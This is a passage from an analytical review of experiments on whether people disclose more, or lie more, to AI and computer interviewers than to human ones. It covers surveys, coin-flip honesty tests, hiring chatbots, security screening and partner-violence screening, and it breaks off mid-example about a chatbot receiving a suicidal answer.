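In one of the larger experiments, Geiecke and Jaravel asked 466 Americans what gives their lives meaning. AI interviews produced 142% more words than open text boxes, and trained sociologists thought the interviews gave a deeper understanding of people's views.

In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked 2,243 US adults about immigration and tariffs. They randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group answered only multiple-choice questions, and another answered the same questions followed by "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" The other three had an AI interview before the multiple-choice questions, after them, or instead of them. The AI's instructions allowed up to three follow-up questions on each issue, though it sometimes asked more.

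People who talked to the AI wrote more than twice as much as people who answered the fixed question, about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs. They also gave more reasons for their views, 0.75 more on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs, which suggests that they weren't just padding their answers. A language model counted the reasons, and the researchers found few clear errors when they checked a sample.

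However, the AI interview included several questions and the fixed version included one. Someone who gets three more questions will probably say more, even if the questions aren't very well chosen. Geiecke and Jaravel cite work by Cuevas and colleagues that better separates the effect of tailoring from the effect of asking more, because everyone in its comparison group got the same follow-ups. People were more satisfied with the tailored questions, but their answers were no richer. An agency might therefore get much of the extra detail by adding "Can you give an example?" to its existing form.

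None of this measures disclosure of anything embarrassing. Writing 70 more words about tariffs doesn't show that a person would be honest about her drinking. There is a little evidence that people mean what they tell these systems. Geiecke and Jaravel describe a study by Chopra and Haaland in which people's interviews about investing predicted the choices they made in a survey eight months later. But few people are ashamed of not owning shares, and a second survey isn't an independent record.

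### Follow-ups that change the answer

An interview can also change what it measures. Austin and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice questions at the end of the survey to see whether people's opinions had changed. The table compares people who answered these questions and then explained their answers with people who were never asked to explain.

| Difference from multiple-choice questions alone | After the fixed question | After AI follow-ups |
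|---|---|---|
| People who changed their immigration answer | 6 points more | 13 points more |
| People who changed their tariff answer | 3 points more | 8 points more |
| Shift away from the middle, immigration | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Shift away from the middle, tariffs | 0.024 | 0.045 |

The first two rows are in percentage points. The last two measure how far people moved towards the ends of a seven-point scale. A shift of 0.064 is tiny, equivalent to about six in every 100 people moving one step further from the middle.

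*AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), from IDEA at The Ohio State University, attributes this polarisation to the AI conversation. The comparison with the fixed question suggests that explaining an opinion to anyone or anything may be enough to cause the polarisation. On immigration, the shifts after the AI conversation and after the fixed question are nearly identical. Only the first is statistically distinguishable from zero, but that doesn't mean the two differ. The AI seems to differ more from the fixed question in how many people it led to change their answers at all.

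The order of the questions also affected some answers. People who talked to the AI before seeing the multiple-choice question were about a third of a point more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, but there was no such effect on tariffs. The AI's instructions included finding out whether people were open to counter-arguments, which may have led some of them to think of counter-arguments themselves.

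Benefit interviews mostly ask for facts, which should be harder to shift than opinions about tariffs. But they also ask for judgements, such as how badly pain limits a person's day. A claimant who spends ten minutes describing her worst mornings may rate her pain higher afterwards than she would have at the start. She would not be lying, and neither rating is obviously the true one. An agency should at least ask everyone for the rating at the same point in the interview. Leading follow-up questions are more dangerous because they can give a witness false memories.

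### Comfort on the telephone

The comfort ratings in *AI Telephone Surveying*, which people gave in a follow-up call, come from an unusual group. In the pilot's second round, the system called 104 members of a US survey panel, none of whom had opted out of automated surveys. Seventy picked up, and 29 of them hung up during the introduction, which told them they were speaking to an AI. The other 41 answered at least one question, 30 finished the survey, and 24 answered the follow-up.

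Comfort ratings come mostly from people who stay on the line, because those who hang up on an AI interviewer rarely give one. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, six of the 24 people who gave ratings said they were more comfortable with the AI than with a human. They gave their ratings to a human interviewer, so some of the others may have avoided saying they preferred the AI out of politeness. Nobody preferred the AI in the first round, when it stuttered and sometimes fell silent. The second round used two survey lengths, and people who got the shorter survey were more comfortable with the same AI, so these ratings partly reflect the length of the call. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) treats its own comfort ratings as evidence only about whether people find the method acceptable.

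Benefit claimants can't hang up as easily as survey respondents can, because they need the money. Those who would have quit a survey stay on the line, and nobody knows how candid they are.

Research on older automated calls also gives reason for caution. *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* compared recorded calls with human callers while many places required social distancing. Among people who agreed to take part, about 96% completed the human calls, and the completion rate for recorded calls was 86.7 percentage points lower. Some people distrusted the calls or feared they would use up their phone credit. People were no more likely to answer questions about whether they were keeping their distance when the calls were recorded, although admitting to a breach could have been embarrassing.

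Language models have made automated calls much easier to sit through. Lang and Eskenazi tested an AI telephone interviewer on 75 people in the United States and 2,739 in Peru. It could ask open questions, give basic clarifications and choose the right next question from earlier answers. Speaking aloud also affects what people report. Tirumala and colleagues cite evidence that some people are more forthcoming by voice than on a web form, and that people round numbers more when they speak than when they type. On the telephone, a claimant might therefore be more willing to mention her cash work but less precise about the hours.

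### Feeling unobserved

After their interviews, five of the 15 students in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be observing or evaluating them. One said it felt "more anonymous". But a researcher, whom the students had met a few minutes earlier, was on the video call throughout, sharing a screen so that the student could hear the bot. People can evidently feel that they have privacy while someone is listening, which benefits an agency but puts a claimant at risk.

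The same lack of an audience led some students to make less effort. One said they "didn't feel the need to delve deeper". Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing the human may make people more willing to raise a subject but less inclined to develop it. This is plausible, but it rests on students' self-reports. The median length of their answers was almost the same with the bot (18.4 words) as with the human researcher afterwards (18.6 words), though the two conversations covered different subjects.

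A couple of people in the telephone pilot also showed signs of low effort, trying to give the same answer to a series of questions without listening to them properly. The developers suspect that people feel freer to do this with an AI because no human is there to mind. Human interviewers are often trained to stop this, but the AI could not detect it.

Ivey and colleagues found that some participants disliked discussing sensitive subjects such as discrimination in detail, but often didn't tell the interviewer. Instead, they used a button to report the question or left a note afterwards. The researchers also ran interviews in which a language model generated the participants' replies. These simulated participants openly declined to discuss some subjects, and the interviewer was then more likely to move on. An agency that tested its system only on simulated claimants could conclude that the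 system backs off when people are upset, and then find that it keeps pressing real claimants.

### Choosing a machine for embarrassing matters

People may prefer an AI precisely when they have something to hide. Some of the French voters whom Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed a week before the 2024 legislative election said they liked talking to the AI because it was non-judgmental. *AI Advisers and the Competence-Judgment Tradeoff in Information Disclosure*, by So, Sussman and Yang, tested this preference directly in three experiments, which Vereckey describes in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*.

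In one experiment, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit-card debt, caused either by unavoidable medical bills or by frivolous spending. Most people wanted to explain the problem to a human adviser unless the cause was embarrassing. Another experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisers seemed. Either enough embarrassment or a sufficiently skilled AI could lead people to choose the machine. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off in which people generally think humans are better advisers but will give up some competence to avoid being judged.

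Those choices were about imaginary problems, but in the remaining experiment people wrote to either a human or an AI adviser about an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own. The researchers encouraged honesty and paid more for fuller disclosure. Two reviewers scored how directly people admitted the cause, how much detail they gave, and whether they tried to justify themselves. Vereckey gives figures only for the justifications, which appeared in 33% of the accounts written to humans and 15% of those written to AI.

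Fewer excuses could mean less worry about being judged, which is how So and his colleagues interpret them. But in an assessment, an excuse may be part of the evidence. Suppose the claimant tells a caseworker that she did a few hours of cash work because her benefit arrived three weeks late and her electricity was about to run out. She might tell a machine only that she did the work. Both answers are true, but the shorter one leaves out circumstances that could lead an official to be lenient. A machine interviewer should therefore ask for the reason when someone admits to something without explaining it.

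The preference for AI in embarrassing cases also makes records from working services hard to interpret. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claimants drink heavily, and that half of them admit it whether a person or a machine asks. If the agency offers a choice, 150 heavy drinkers and 250 other claimants might pick the machine. It would then record 75 admissions in 400 interviews, or 19%, while human caseworkers would record 25 in 600, or 4%. The machine would appear more than four times as effective at getting heavy drinkers to admit it, even though the choice of interviewer had not changed anyone's answer.

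So also warns that an AI loses its appeal if people worry that a human will eventually see what they wrote. Benefit claimants have good reason to worry about this.

### Why results from scripted computers may not transfer

The Cook County experiment used the same wording in every version, but a language-model interviewer asks different people different questions. For example, two claimants might drink the same amount, but only one mentions a nightcap when the interviewer asks about sleep. It then asks her four questions about alcohol. The other says only that she sleeps badly, so it asks about her mattress. Only the first woman's file records drinking, although both were equally honest. To measure candour, an experiment would need to ask everyone the same sensitive questions, whatever else the interviewer asks.

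A language-model interviewer can also paraphrase what a person confesses, and students in the study by Zhang and colleagues who liked the bot's listening mentioned this. Someone who feels heard may say more, or may start to care what the listener thinks. Tirumala and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rhim and others in which more conversational chatbots elicited more disclosure and slightly more social desirability bias. Both can increase together because a person can disclose more while still describing her behavior favorably.

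The bot in the study by Zhang and colleagues often praised students' answers, and sometimes endorsed an opinion before the student had settled on one. If a machine is similarly sympathetic each time a claimant describes a symptom, she may describe more symptoms, whether or not she has them.

Developers sometimes overlook these differences. *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya*, a developer's presentation, states that "People Disclose More Honestly to AI" and cites the USC research and the student chatbot experiment by Schuetzler and colleagues. Neither used a language model, and students in the chatbot experiment reported less drinking to the chatbot that gave more relevant replies. The developer proposes a sensible trial that would randomly assign 800 people to a human or AI telephone call about vaccines and include several measures of honesty,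 among them a social-desirability scale and a randomised-response question. Checking participants' reported vaccinations against clinic records would make the trial much more informative.

Some findings about language-model interviewers will also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues treat their percentages as describing only one 2025 model, and a newer one may well ask a single question at a time. They expect people's reactions to being interviewed by a machine to last longer than the machine's faults as an interviewer.

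The participants in these experiments had little reason to lie. The students got a lunch voucher or a gift card, and the people discussing tariffs got three dollars whatever they said. In *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) designed an experiment with more at stake, in which real job applicants get a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them.

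## Honesty when a false answer pays

In most experiments on machine interviewers, people gain nothing by lying. They feel less embarrassed with a machine, which helps them admit things to it but could also help them lie to it when they would benefit. For example, a claimant who would be embarrassed to lie to a caseworker may be comfortable typing the same lie into a chatbot.

Suppose the disability claimant is deciding whether to hide a fact. Hiding it may bring her money and spare her embarrassment, but she may also feel uncomfortable about lying and fear a penalty. She'll hide it if:

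Money gained + embarrassment avoided > discomfort of lying + expected penalty

A machine probably reduces both the embarrassment of telling the truth and the discomfort of lying, so its effect on her honesty depends on which it reduces more. If she isn't ashamed of her cash work, the machine can only make lying about it more comfortable. If she is ashamed of her drinking and also fears what the agency will do about it, the effect could go either way. She may also expect a different penalty for lying, since she may think a machine is better or worse than a person at catching lies.

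### Reporting coin flips for money

Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, tested the discomfort of lying by asking people to report coin flips, which embarrass nobody. An experimenter contacted students in Zurich on Skype, who were usually at home, and asked them to flip a coin ten times and write down the results. For each flip, a table showed whether heads or tails would win 2 Swiss francs (about $2). Nobody else saw the coin, and a student who reported ten wins earned 20 francs.

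The experiment had 468 participants in two rounds, a year apart. The researchers randomly assigned them to report their results in an audio-only call with the experimenter, a text chat with the experimenter, an online form, or a call to an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. The wording was always the same, and participants answered only "heads" or "tails". They knew that nobody would ask follow-up questions, so those who spoke to a person didn't have to defend a lucky streak.

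If someone reports nine wins, there's no way to tell whether she lied or was lucky. But a large group of honest people should win about half their flips. Let *c* be the share of losing flips that people report as wins, and assume that nobody reports a win as a loss. Then:

Reported success rate = 0.5 + 0.5*c*

The first 0.5 is the share of flips that people win and report truthfully, and 0.5*c* is the share they lose but report as wins. Maréchal and colleagues use the same equation, with *m* in place of *c*, and rearrange it to *m* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the reported success rate. In the first round, people using the form reported winning 62.0% of their flips, which gives a cheating rate of 2 × 0.62 − 1, or 24%.

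| How people reported | Round | Reported wins | Losing flips reported as wins | 95% confidence interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a person | 1 | 53.5% | 7.0% | 0–14% |
| Call to a person | 2 | 54.0% | 8.0% | 1–15% |
| Chat with a person | 1 | 55.9% | 11.8% | 5–19% |
| Call to a recorded voice | 2 | 60.1% | 20.2% | 11–29% |
| Online form | 1 | 62.0% | 24.0% | 16–32% |
| Online form | 2 | 61.3% | 22.6% | 13–32% |

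Over both rounds, the cheating rate was 7.6% for calls to a person and 23.4% for the form, about three times as high. The exact ratio is uncertain because the formula doubles any error in the success rate, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers simulated the first round 10,000 times, only six simulations produced a difference as large as the real one.

The cheating rate is a share of flips, so a rate of 24% could mean that about a quarter of people lied about every loss, or that everyone lied about a quarter of their losses. Some people clearly lied a lot. In the first round, 7% of those using the form reported ten wins out of ten, which should happen to about one honest person in a thousand.

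People who reported to a human also cheated, but by less. In the first round, about a third of callers reported exactly six wins, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. An implausible eight or more wins were claimed by 8.4% of people reporting to a human and 20.9% of those reporting to a machine, compared with 5.5% expected if everyone was honest. Six or seven wins were about equally common in both groups.

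Maréchal and colleagues conclude that people don't want to look dishonest to another person. If benefit claimants behave similarly, a human interviewer would discourage big lies more than small ones. A claimant who worked six hours might report four to either a person or a machine, but deny working at all only to a machine.

### Why people lied more to the machine

The experimenters knew every participant's name and email address regardless of the reporting method, so actual anonymity can't explain the difference. Hearing a human voice had little effect, since people cheated about as much with the recording as with the silent form. When a person received the answers, typing instead of speaking also made no clear difference. The remaining explanation is that people were more honest when a human received their answers.

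In a separate survey, Maréchal and colleagues asked 156 people to imagine reporting to a person and to the recorded voice. Respondents expected to care much less about the impression they made on the experimenter when reporting to the recording. They also guessed that participants had reported an average of 7.3 wins to the recording and 5.9 to a person. The actual averages were about 6.0 and 5.4, so respondents were right that participants reported more wins to the recording, but they overestimated the lying.

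This explanation fits the virtual-human experiments, in which people feared judgement less when they thought no human was in control. But feeling less judged made people more open in those interviews, whereas here it seems to have made them less honest.

The participants were mostly students in their twenties, they could win only small amounts, and they couldn't be caught. The recorded voice also couldn't react to a suspicious result. A language-model interviewer could say that ten wins out of ten is remarkable and ask whether the person is sure, which might restore some of the discomfort of lying.

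Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Hoffman and others in which a watching robot with human features reduced cheating about as much as a watching human. An interviewer that seems to be watching may therefore keep people more honest about money. But feeling watched could also discourage the claimant from mentioning her suicidal thoughts.

### Who chooses to report to a machine

Maréchal and colleagues ran a second experiment with 380 new participants to find out whether dishonest people prefer machines. Everyone first flipped a coin ten times and reported the results on an online form. They then chose whether to report another ten flips by phone to a person or on a form. About half chose each option.

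People who had claimed more wins the first time were more likely to choose the form, by about 6 percentage points for each win above five. At that rate, someone who had claimed ten wins would be about 30 points more likely to choose it than someone who had claimed five.

The researchers suggest that companies could let customers choose between a form and a phone call with a person, then investigate those who choose the form. That would be a weak test. Only 88 people went on to report the second set of flips, and even those who chose the phone claimed to win 59.7% of the time, which implies that they misreported 19% of their losses. Those who chose the form claimed to win 65.9% of the time, which implies that they misreported 32%. If half of all customers choose each method, investigating everyone who uses the form would cover about 62% of the false reports, compared with 50% for investigating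 half of all customers at random.

An agency that investigated claimants for choosing a machine interviewer over a caseworker could be unfair to honest people who are embarrassed and want privacy. In a study by So, Sussman and Yang, people were more willing to choose an AI adviser when their financial problem was embarrassing. Dishonest claimants could also avoid suspicion by choosing a caseworker once they learned of the policy.

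### Undeclared income and contrary results

LaMothe and Bobek (2020) studied a lie much like the claimant's denial of her cash work. According to a Jotwell review by Kathleen DeLaney Thomas, a law professor, they asked 211 people to read about a taxpayer who had earned $5,000 of unreported income. In one version, tax software asked her whether she had any more income to report, and in the other a human tax preparer did. People who read the software version thought she was more likely to leave the income out.

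Participants predicted what a fictional taxpayer would do, which may differ from what they would do themselves. Thomas points out that the effect could be larger in real life, because the human preparer in the story communicated by email, while many real taxpayers talk to their preparers.

LaMothe and Bobek offer two explanations. People may be less comfortable lying to a human, and they may think a human is more likely to notice. Participants rated the human preparer as more likely to detect a lie and felt more social presence with the human. In the coin experiment nobody could prove a lie, so fear of detection is a less likely explanation there. The researchers also found no sign that cautious people reacted more strongly to the human.

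An agency has some control over the risk of detection. The tax software didn't try to catch lies, but a benefit agency's chatbot could check a claimant's answers against payroll records while she was still typing. If she knew this, the chatbot might deter her from lying more than a caseworker would. It would deter her less from lying about cash work, which usually leaves no payroll record.

A machine that checks people's answers may also deter lying less than a human checker would. In Murakami and Taguchi's *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?*, people playing a laboratory tax game complied less when a computer audited them than when another participant did.

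Maréchal and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, by Abeler and others (2014) and by Conrads and Lotz (2015), that found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer reports. They object that people on the telephone both spoke and dealt with a human, so these experiments could not separate the two effects. But their own comparison of the call and the form has the same problem, and it found a large difference. Their chat results also suggest that whether people speak or type matters little. The experiments may disagree because their participants or tasks differed, and the disagreement is a reason not to treat the threefold increase as typical.

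### Screening for security clearances

People applying for a security clearance have stronger reasons to hide things, since admitting to drug use or a crime can end a career. The US National Center for Credibility Assessment, which trains the military's lie-detector examiners, tested an automated interviewer for clearance screening. In *The effectiveness of a national security screening interview*, Pollina and Barretta (2014) studied a talking head on a screen that followed a branching script. The participants were 120 US Army trainees in a mock clearance interview, according to Gizmodo's *Job Applicants Admit More to a Computer Avatar, Says U.S. Gov't Study*.

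In the study described in Vice's *Robots Are Going to Be Doing National Security Clearance Interviews*, researchers attached sensors to measure each trainee's heart and skin responses, then left the room while an avatar interviewed the trainee. The trainees disclosed significantly more about alcohol and mental health to the avatar than on a questionnaire, but a similar amount about drugs and crime. At the end of each topic, the avatar asked whether they wanted to discuss anything else, and more than 10% of the trainees added something.

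One would expect this pattern if the avatar reduced embarrassment but not fear of the consequences. Heavy drinking and depression are embarrassing, while drug use and crimes are more likely to end an application or lead to charges. But trainees can also fear that a mental health problem will hurt their careers. And because the interview was a mock one, it's unclear how much they thought was at stake.

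The researchers compared the avatar with a questionnaire, not a human interviewer, so the study doesn't show that people tell a machine more than they tell a person. The sensors could also have affected the results, because trainees who thought the equipment could detect lies had a reason to confess to any interviewer, human or machine.

An avatar openly designed to judge honesty could have a similar effect. BORDERS, a University of Arizona research centre, field-tested one at a border enrolment centre in Nogales, Arizona. The avatar interviews applicants for a trusted-traveller programme while cameras, microphones and eye trackers look for signs of deception. Without a comparison group, such a test can't show whether people admit more to the avatar.

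The US Navy used a computer questionnaire to screen applicants for sensitive jobs in the 1990s. Wiskoff, Zimmerman and Moore, in *Developing and Implementing a Computer-Administered Personnel Security Screening Questionnaire*, analysed 1,870 completed records. About 83% contained something potentially damaging. Many of the admissions were minor, and traffic violations were the most common legal problem. Among the 360 applicants with a drug issue, 98% had used marijuana, but only 13% of those users admitted using it in the past six months.

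Applicants may have been more willing to admit old marijuana use than recent use, or they may have stopped using it before applying. The records don't show which, because the Navy had no comparison group and didn't check the answers. The records also leave out many applicants whom the Navy rejected outright. A Navy job classifier administered each questionnaire, so the applicants weren't answering a machine in private.

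Some classifiers delayed using the system because they feared it would make training places harder to fill, and recruiters worried about losing applicants. A human interviewer who benefits when an applicant passes may not press hard for a damaging answer. A program that asks everyone the same questions would at least remove that temptation, provided that staff use it as intended.

### Personality tests and hiring chatbots

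Job applicants have a reason to flatter themselves. In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (2025), Dukanovic and Krpan studied 159 people in Serbia and Montenegro. Of these, 45 were applying for jobs at a bank, and the rest were professionals who weren't being considered for a job. Everyone completed an ordinary personality questionnaire and a 13-item test of how much they exaggerated their virtues. They then answered at least 15 open questions from a chatbot, which used a language model to score their personality.

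Dukanovic and Krpan matched 33 applicants with 33 similar people from the other group. The applicants scored about 4.6 points higher on the 13-point test of exaggerated virtue. On the questionnaire, they also described themselves as more open, conscientious, outgoing and agreeable. The chatbot's personality scores didn't differ significantly between the two groups, and the researchers conclude that the chatbot resists social desirability bias.

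A measure can also appear to resist bias because it measures the trait poorly. The chatbot's scores correlated with the questionnaire's at about 0.44 for extraversion and 0.45 for conscientiousness, where 1 is perfect agreement. For neuroticism, the correlation was close to zero. If the scores contain a lot of random error, a real difference between applicants and other people would be hard to detect with only 66 participants.

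The questionnaire's conscientiousness score predicted people's education, but the chatbot's scores didn't. No score from either method significantly predicted the seniority of people's jobs. Neither education nor seniority measures how well someone does a job, so the study gives little indication of which method would choose better employees.

The applicants may not have tried as hard to impress the chatbot as they did on the questionnaire. The researchers told them that a consultant would write reports based on their psychometric tests, which some may have taken to mean that only the questionnaire counted. Dukanovic also runs the recruitment company that arranged the study. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to apply for a job. A better test would tell all applicants that the chatbot's score counts and compare some of their answers with references or work records.

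### Job applicants interviewed by AI

The strongest experiment with real consequences is in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025). A recruitment company filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, which covered topics such as commuting, shift work, experience and career goals.

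The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. A benefit agency could honestly give a similar notice. But everyone in the AI group received the notice, so the experiment can't show whether it made applicants more guarded.

| Result | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average topics covered, out of 14 | 5.53 | 6.78 |
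| Interviews covering at least 10 topics | 25% | 50% |
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Applicants who started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Applicants still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI collected information on more topics, which doesn't show that applicants were more candid with it. A topic counted as covered if the interviewer asked about it and the applicant gave a reply with some substance. Human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, compared with about 7% for the AI. An applicant who lived too far away might answer two questions from a human and ten from the AI while being equally honest with both.

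About 5% of applicants ended the AI's interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the system broke down in another 7% of interviews. Despite these failures, the AI's interviews covered more topics on average than the human interviewers' did.

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI gathered information more relevant to hiring. Applicants interviewed by the AI gave more of the kinds of answers that predicted offers in human interviews, such as those with a richer vocabulary. They didn't do better on the standardised tests, so the extra offers don't seem to come from a more able group. But recruiters graded both the interviews they had conducted themselves and the AI's, and may have judged the AI's more generously. They also gave less weight to the interview score, and more to the language test, when the AI had done the interviewing.

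The researchers report no check on whether the applicants' answers were true. An applicant could gain by claiming to like night shifts or by overstating her experience. If the AI had made such lies much easier, its hires might have left sooner. In both groups, 82% of those who started work were still employed a month later. This is mildly reassuring, but people leave call centres for many reasons, and an applicant who lied about her experience might still stay.

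When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. They scored slightly lower on the language and analytical tests than those who chose a human, perhaps because weaker applicants hoped a machine would judge them less harshly. But the AI could also interview people sooner, often immediately, and applicants may have just wanted to get the interview over with. Because so many people chose the AI, the choice alone is weak evidence about anyone's honesty.

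Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reviewed 40 works on AI recruitment and found none establishing that AI can safely make final hiring decisions alone. If applicants thought the AI would decide, they might try harder to work out which answers it rewards. Results from an AI that only asks questions may therefore not apply to one that also decides.

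### Embarrassment and profit together

A machine interviewer's effect on disclosure should depend on whether a fact is embarrassing to admit and whether the person gains by hiding it. The table gives the evidence for each combination, with an example from the disability claimant's case.

| | Hiding it doesn't pay | Hiding it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing to admit | Many survey experiments find more disclosure to a machine. A few checks against records find better accuracy, but others find no gain. Example: suicidal thoughts. | Little evidence, and mixed. Trainees told an avatar more than a questionnaire about alcohol and mental health, but not about drugs or crime. People caught committing benefit fraud admitted it no more often to a computer than to a human. Example: heavy drinking that she fears the agency will hold against her. |
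| Not embarrassing to admit | Some evidence, mostly of little difference. The method barely changed answers about diet, exercise or owning a bicycle. Example: the date she left her last job. | Experimental evidence of more lying to a machine, from coin flips for small sums, a tax game and a story about a taxpayer. Two earlier experiments found no clear difference. Example: cash work that she isn't ashamed of. |

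Many of the hardest questions in a benefit interview belong in the top right cell. A question about a claimant's cash work belongs there too if she is ashamed of the work, and a machine might make it easier for her either to confess or to deny it. No single study here randomly assigned people to a human or a machine, asked about something both shameful and against their interest to admit, let the answer affect a real decision, and checked whether the answer was true.

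The table covers facts that people hide, but claimants can also invent things. Someone who reports a losing coin flip as a win hides the real result and invents a false one, so the coin experiment is also a reason to watch for exaggerated symptoms.

Even a modest increase in lying could cancel the benefit of greater openness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claimants have a severe symptom that they find embarrassing, and an extra 20% of them mention it when a machine conducts the interview. That adds 60 true reports. If an extra 8.6% of the other 700 also invent the symptom, that adds about 60 false ones.

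In the second round of the coin experiment, people misreported about 12 percentage points more of their losing flips to the recorded voice than to a person. The increase could be much smaller among claimants, who may have to see a doctor and could lose their benefits if caught. But for a rarer symptom, a smaller increase in lying would be enough to offset the gain from openness. If only 100 of the 1,000 claimants had the symptom, the same improvement in openness would add 20 true reports, and false reports from about 2% of the other 900 could offset them.

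## Medical interviews: screening trials and data from working services

In clinical trials, machine interviewers have had a modest advantage at best, even though medicine should suit them. Job applicants and benefit claimants can gain by lying, but a patient who lies about her symptoms risks getting the wrong treatment, so patients probably hide things out of shame more often than for gain. Clinics also need someone to act when a patient tells a machine that she is in danger, a problem that anonymous surveys mostly avoid.

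Doctors began using computers to interview patients in the 1960s, when Slack, Van Cura and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin wrote a program that took allergy histories. It showed each question on a screen and chose the next one based on the patient's answer. In *Psychiatrists and a Computer as Interrogators of Patients with Alcohol-Related Illnesses* (1977), patients reported heavier drinking to a computer than to psychiatrists. Their doctors already knew that they had a drinking problem, so they probably risked little by admitting to a few more drinks.

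### Asking about partner violence

Women may hide a partner's violence out of shame, or because they fear what he will do if he finds out they told someone. *Approaches to screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings* (MacMillan et al., 2006) compared face-to-face interviews with a doctor or nurse, paper questionnaires and computer questionnaires at emergency departments, family practices and women's health clinics in Ontario. The researchers randomly assigned one method to each clinic day or shift. Of 2,602 eligible women, only 141 refused to take part.

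Between 4.1% and 17.7% of the women reported violence in the past year, depending on the clinic, the method and which of two short questionnaires the researchers used. The method did not significantly affect the overall rate. Women liked the face-to-face interview least, but were no more likely to disclose violence to the computer.

Both short questionnaires missed about half of the women whom a longer one, the Composite Abuse Scale, identified as abused. If the longer scale identified 100 of 1,000 women as abused, the more sensitive short questionnaire would detect 49 of them and wrongly flag 57 others. The longer scale also relies on women's own answers, so it can't detect abuse that a woman conceals on every questionnaire. But many women who reported abuse on the longer scale didn't screen positive on the short ones, which suggests that the choice of questions may matter more than who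 or what asks them.

Hussain, Sprague and colleagues (2015) combined six randomised trials in *A Comparison of the Types of Screening Tool Administration Methods* and reported in the abstract that computers increased the odds of disclosure by 37% compared with face-to-face interviews. That percentage seems to be a mistake, because their odds ratio of 0.63 means that the odds were 37% lower face to face than on a computer, or 59% higher on a computer than face to face. The table inverts this ratio and shows what each result would mean if 10% of women disclosed violence by the second method in the row.

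| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Disclosure by the first method, if 10% by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face or paper | 1.02 | 0.77–1.35 | 10% (8–13%) |
| Computer or face to face | 1.59 | 0.77–3.23 | 15% (8–26%) |
| Computer or paper | 1.23 | 0.92–1.64 | 12% (9–15%) |

Hussain and colleagues conclude that computers lead to more disclosure. Their best estimates favour computers, but both intervals include no effect and a slight reduction in disclosure.

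Asking the same women both ways gives a clearer idea of what a clinic would gain and lose by screening on a computer. The review *Effectiveness of ICT-based intimate partner violence interventions* describes a study of 250 women, of whom 85 (34%) disclosed violence on a computer and 67 (27%) disclosed it to a health professional in person. Sixty disclosed it both ways, about 24 did so only on the computer, and the totals imply that about seven did so only in person. Screening only by computer would have identified more women overall but missed those seven. However, another study in the same review, at a nutrition programme for mothers and young children, found that women were less likely to disclose violence by computer than in person.

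Patients may disclose more to a computer partly because staff ask the questions badly. In *Universal Screening in Primary Care Practices by Self-administered Tablet vs Nursing Staff*, tablet screening detected more than twice as many patients with concerns that might need immediate attention as verbal screening did. The researchers suggest that busy staff may paraphrase the questions or ask them in a leading way. A nurse who asks "No trouble at home?" makes it easy to say no. The study wasn't randomised, so the two groups of patients may also have differed. Training nurses to read the questions as written might close part of the gap.

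Shame still seems to affect what some women disclose. *Tools for the identification of victims of domestic abuse and modern slavery* reviews seven studies suggesting that people disclose stigmatised problems more readily when a computer asks. In one, participants felt ashamed of the abuse and said they decided to report it partly because they saw the computer as non-judgemental.

### What clinicians do with the answer

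A disclosure to a machine can help a patient only if it reaches someone who acts on it. *Computer-assisted screening for intimate partner violence and control* (Ahmad, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2009) tested whether this happened at a family practice in Toronto. Before seeing the doctor, 144 women answered questions on a computer, which produced a report on their health risks for the medical chart. Another 149 received ordinary care. The researchers then listened to recordings of the appointments.

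Opportunities to discuss violence or controlling behaviour were 1.4 times as common with the report (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.9). Doctors detected twice as many women at risk, but the interval for that result was 0.9 to 4.1, so chance could explain it. Neither result shows that women were more candid with the computer, because women in the other group might have said the same things if anyone had asked.

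MacMillan's team followed women for much longer in *Screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings* (2009). The team randomly assigned 6,743 women to complete a screening questionnaire either before or after their appointment. If a woman screened positive before her appointment, her clinician received the result and was free to decide how to respond.

The medical news site MDedge reported in *Study: Partner Violence Screening Not Effective* that 44% of screened women said they had discussed violence with the clinician, compared with 8% of unscreened women. These figures apparently cover the women who reported abuse. If so, more than half of the screened women who had just disclosed violence on a form didn't discuss it with the clinician who had the result.

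Eighteen months later, 46% of the screened women and 53% of the unscreened women had experienced violence again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The screened women's quality of life improved slightly more, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the roughly four in ten women who had dropped out. MacMillan and her colleagues suggest that the results might have been better if clinicians could have referred the women to an effective treatment or service. A machine that doubled disclosure would not give clinicians such a treatment or service.

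### How a disclosure of suicidal thoughts can go unanswered

A suicidal patient may need help within hours. Suppose the disability claimant opens her clinic's chatbot late on a Friday evening. It gives her the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire whose ninth question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting herself. She answers "nearly every day".

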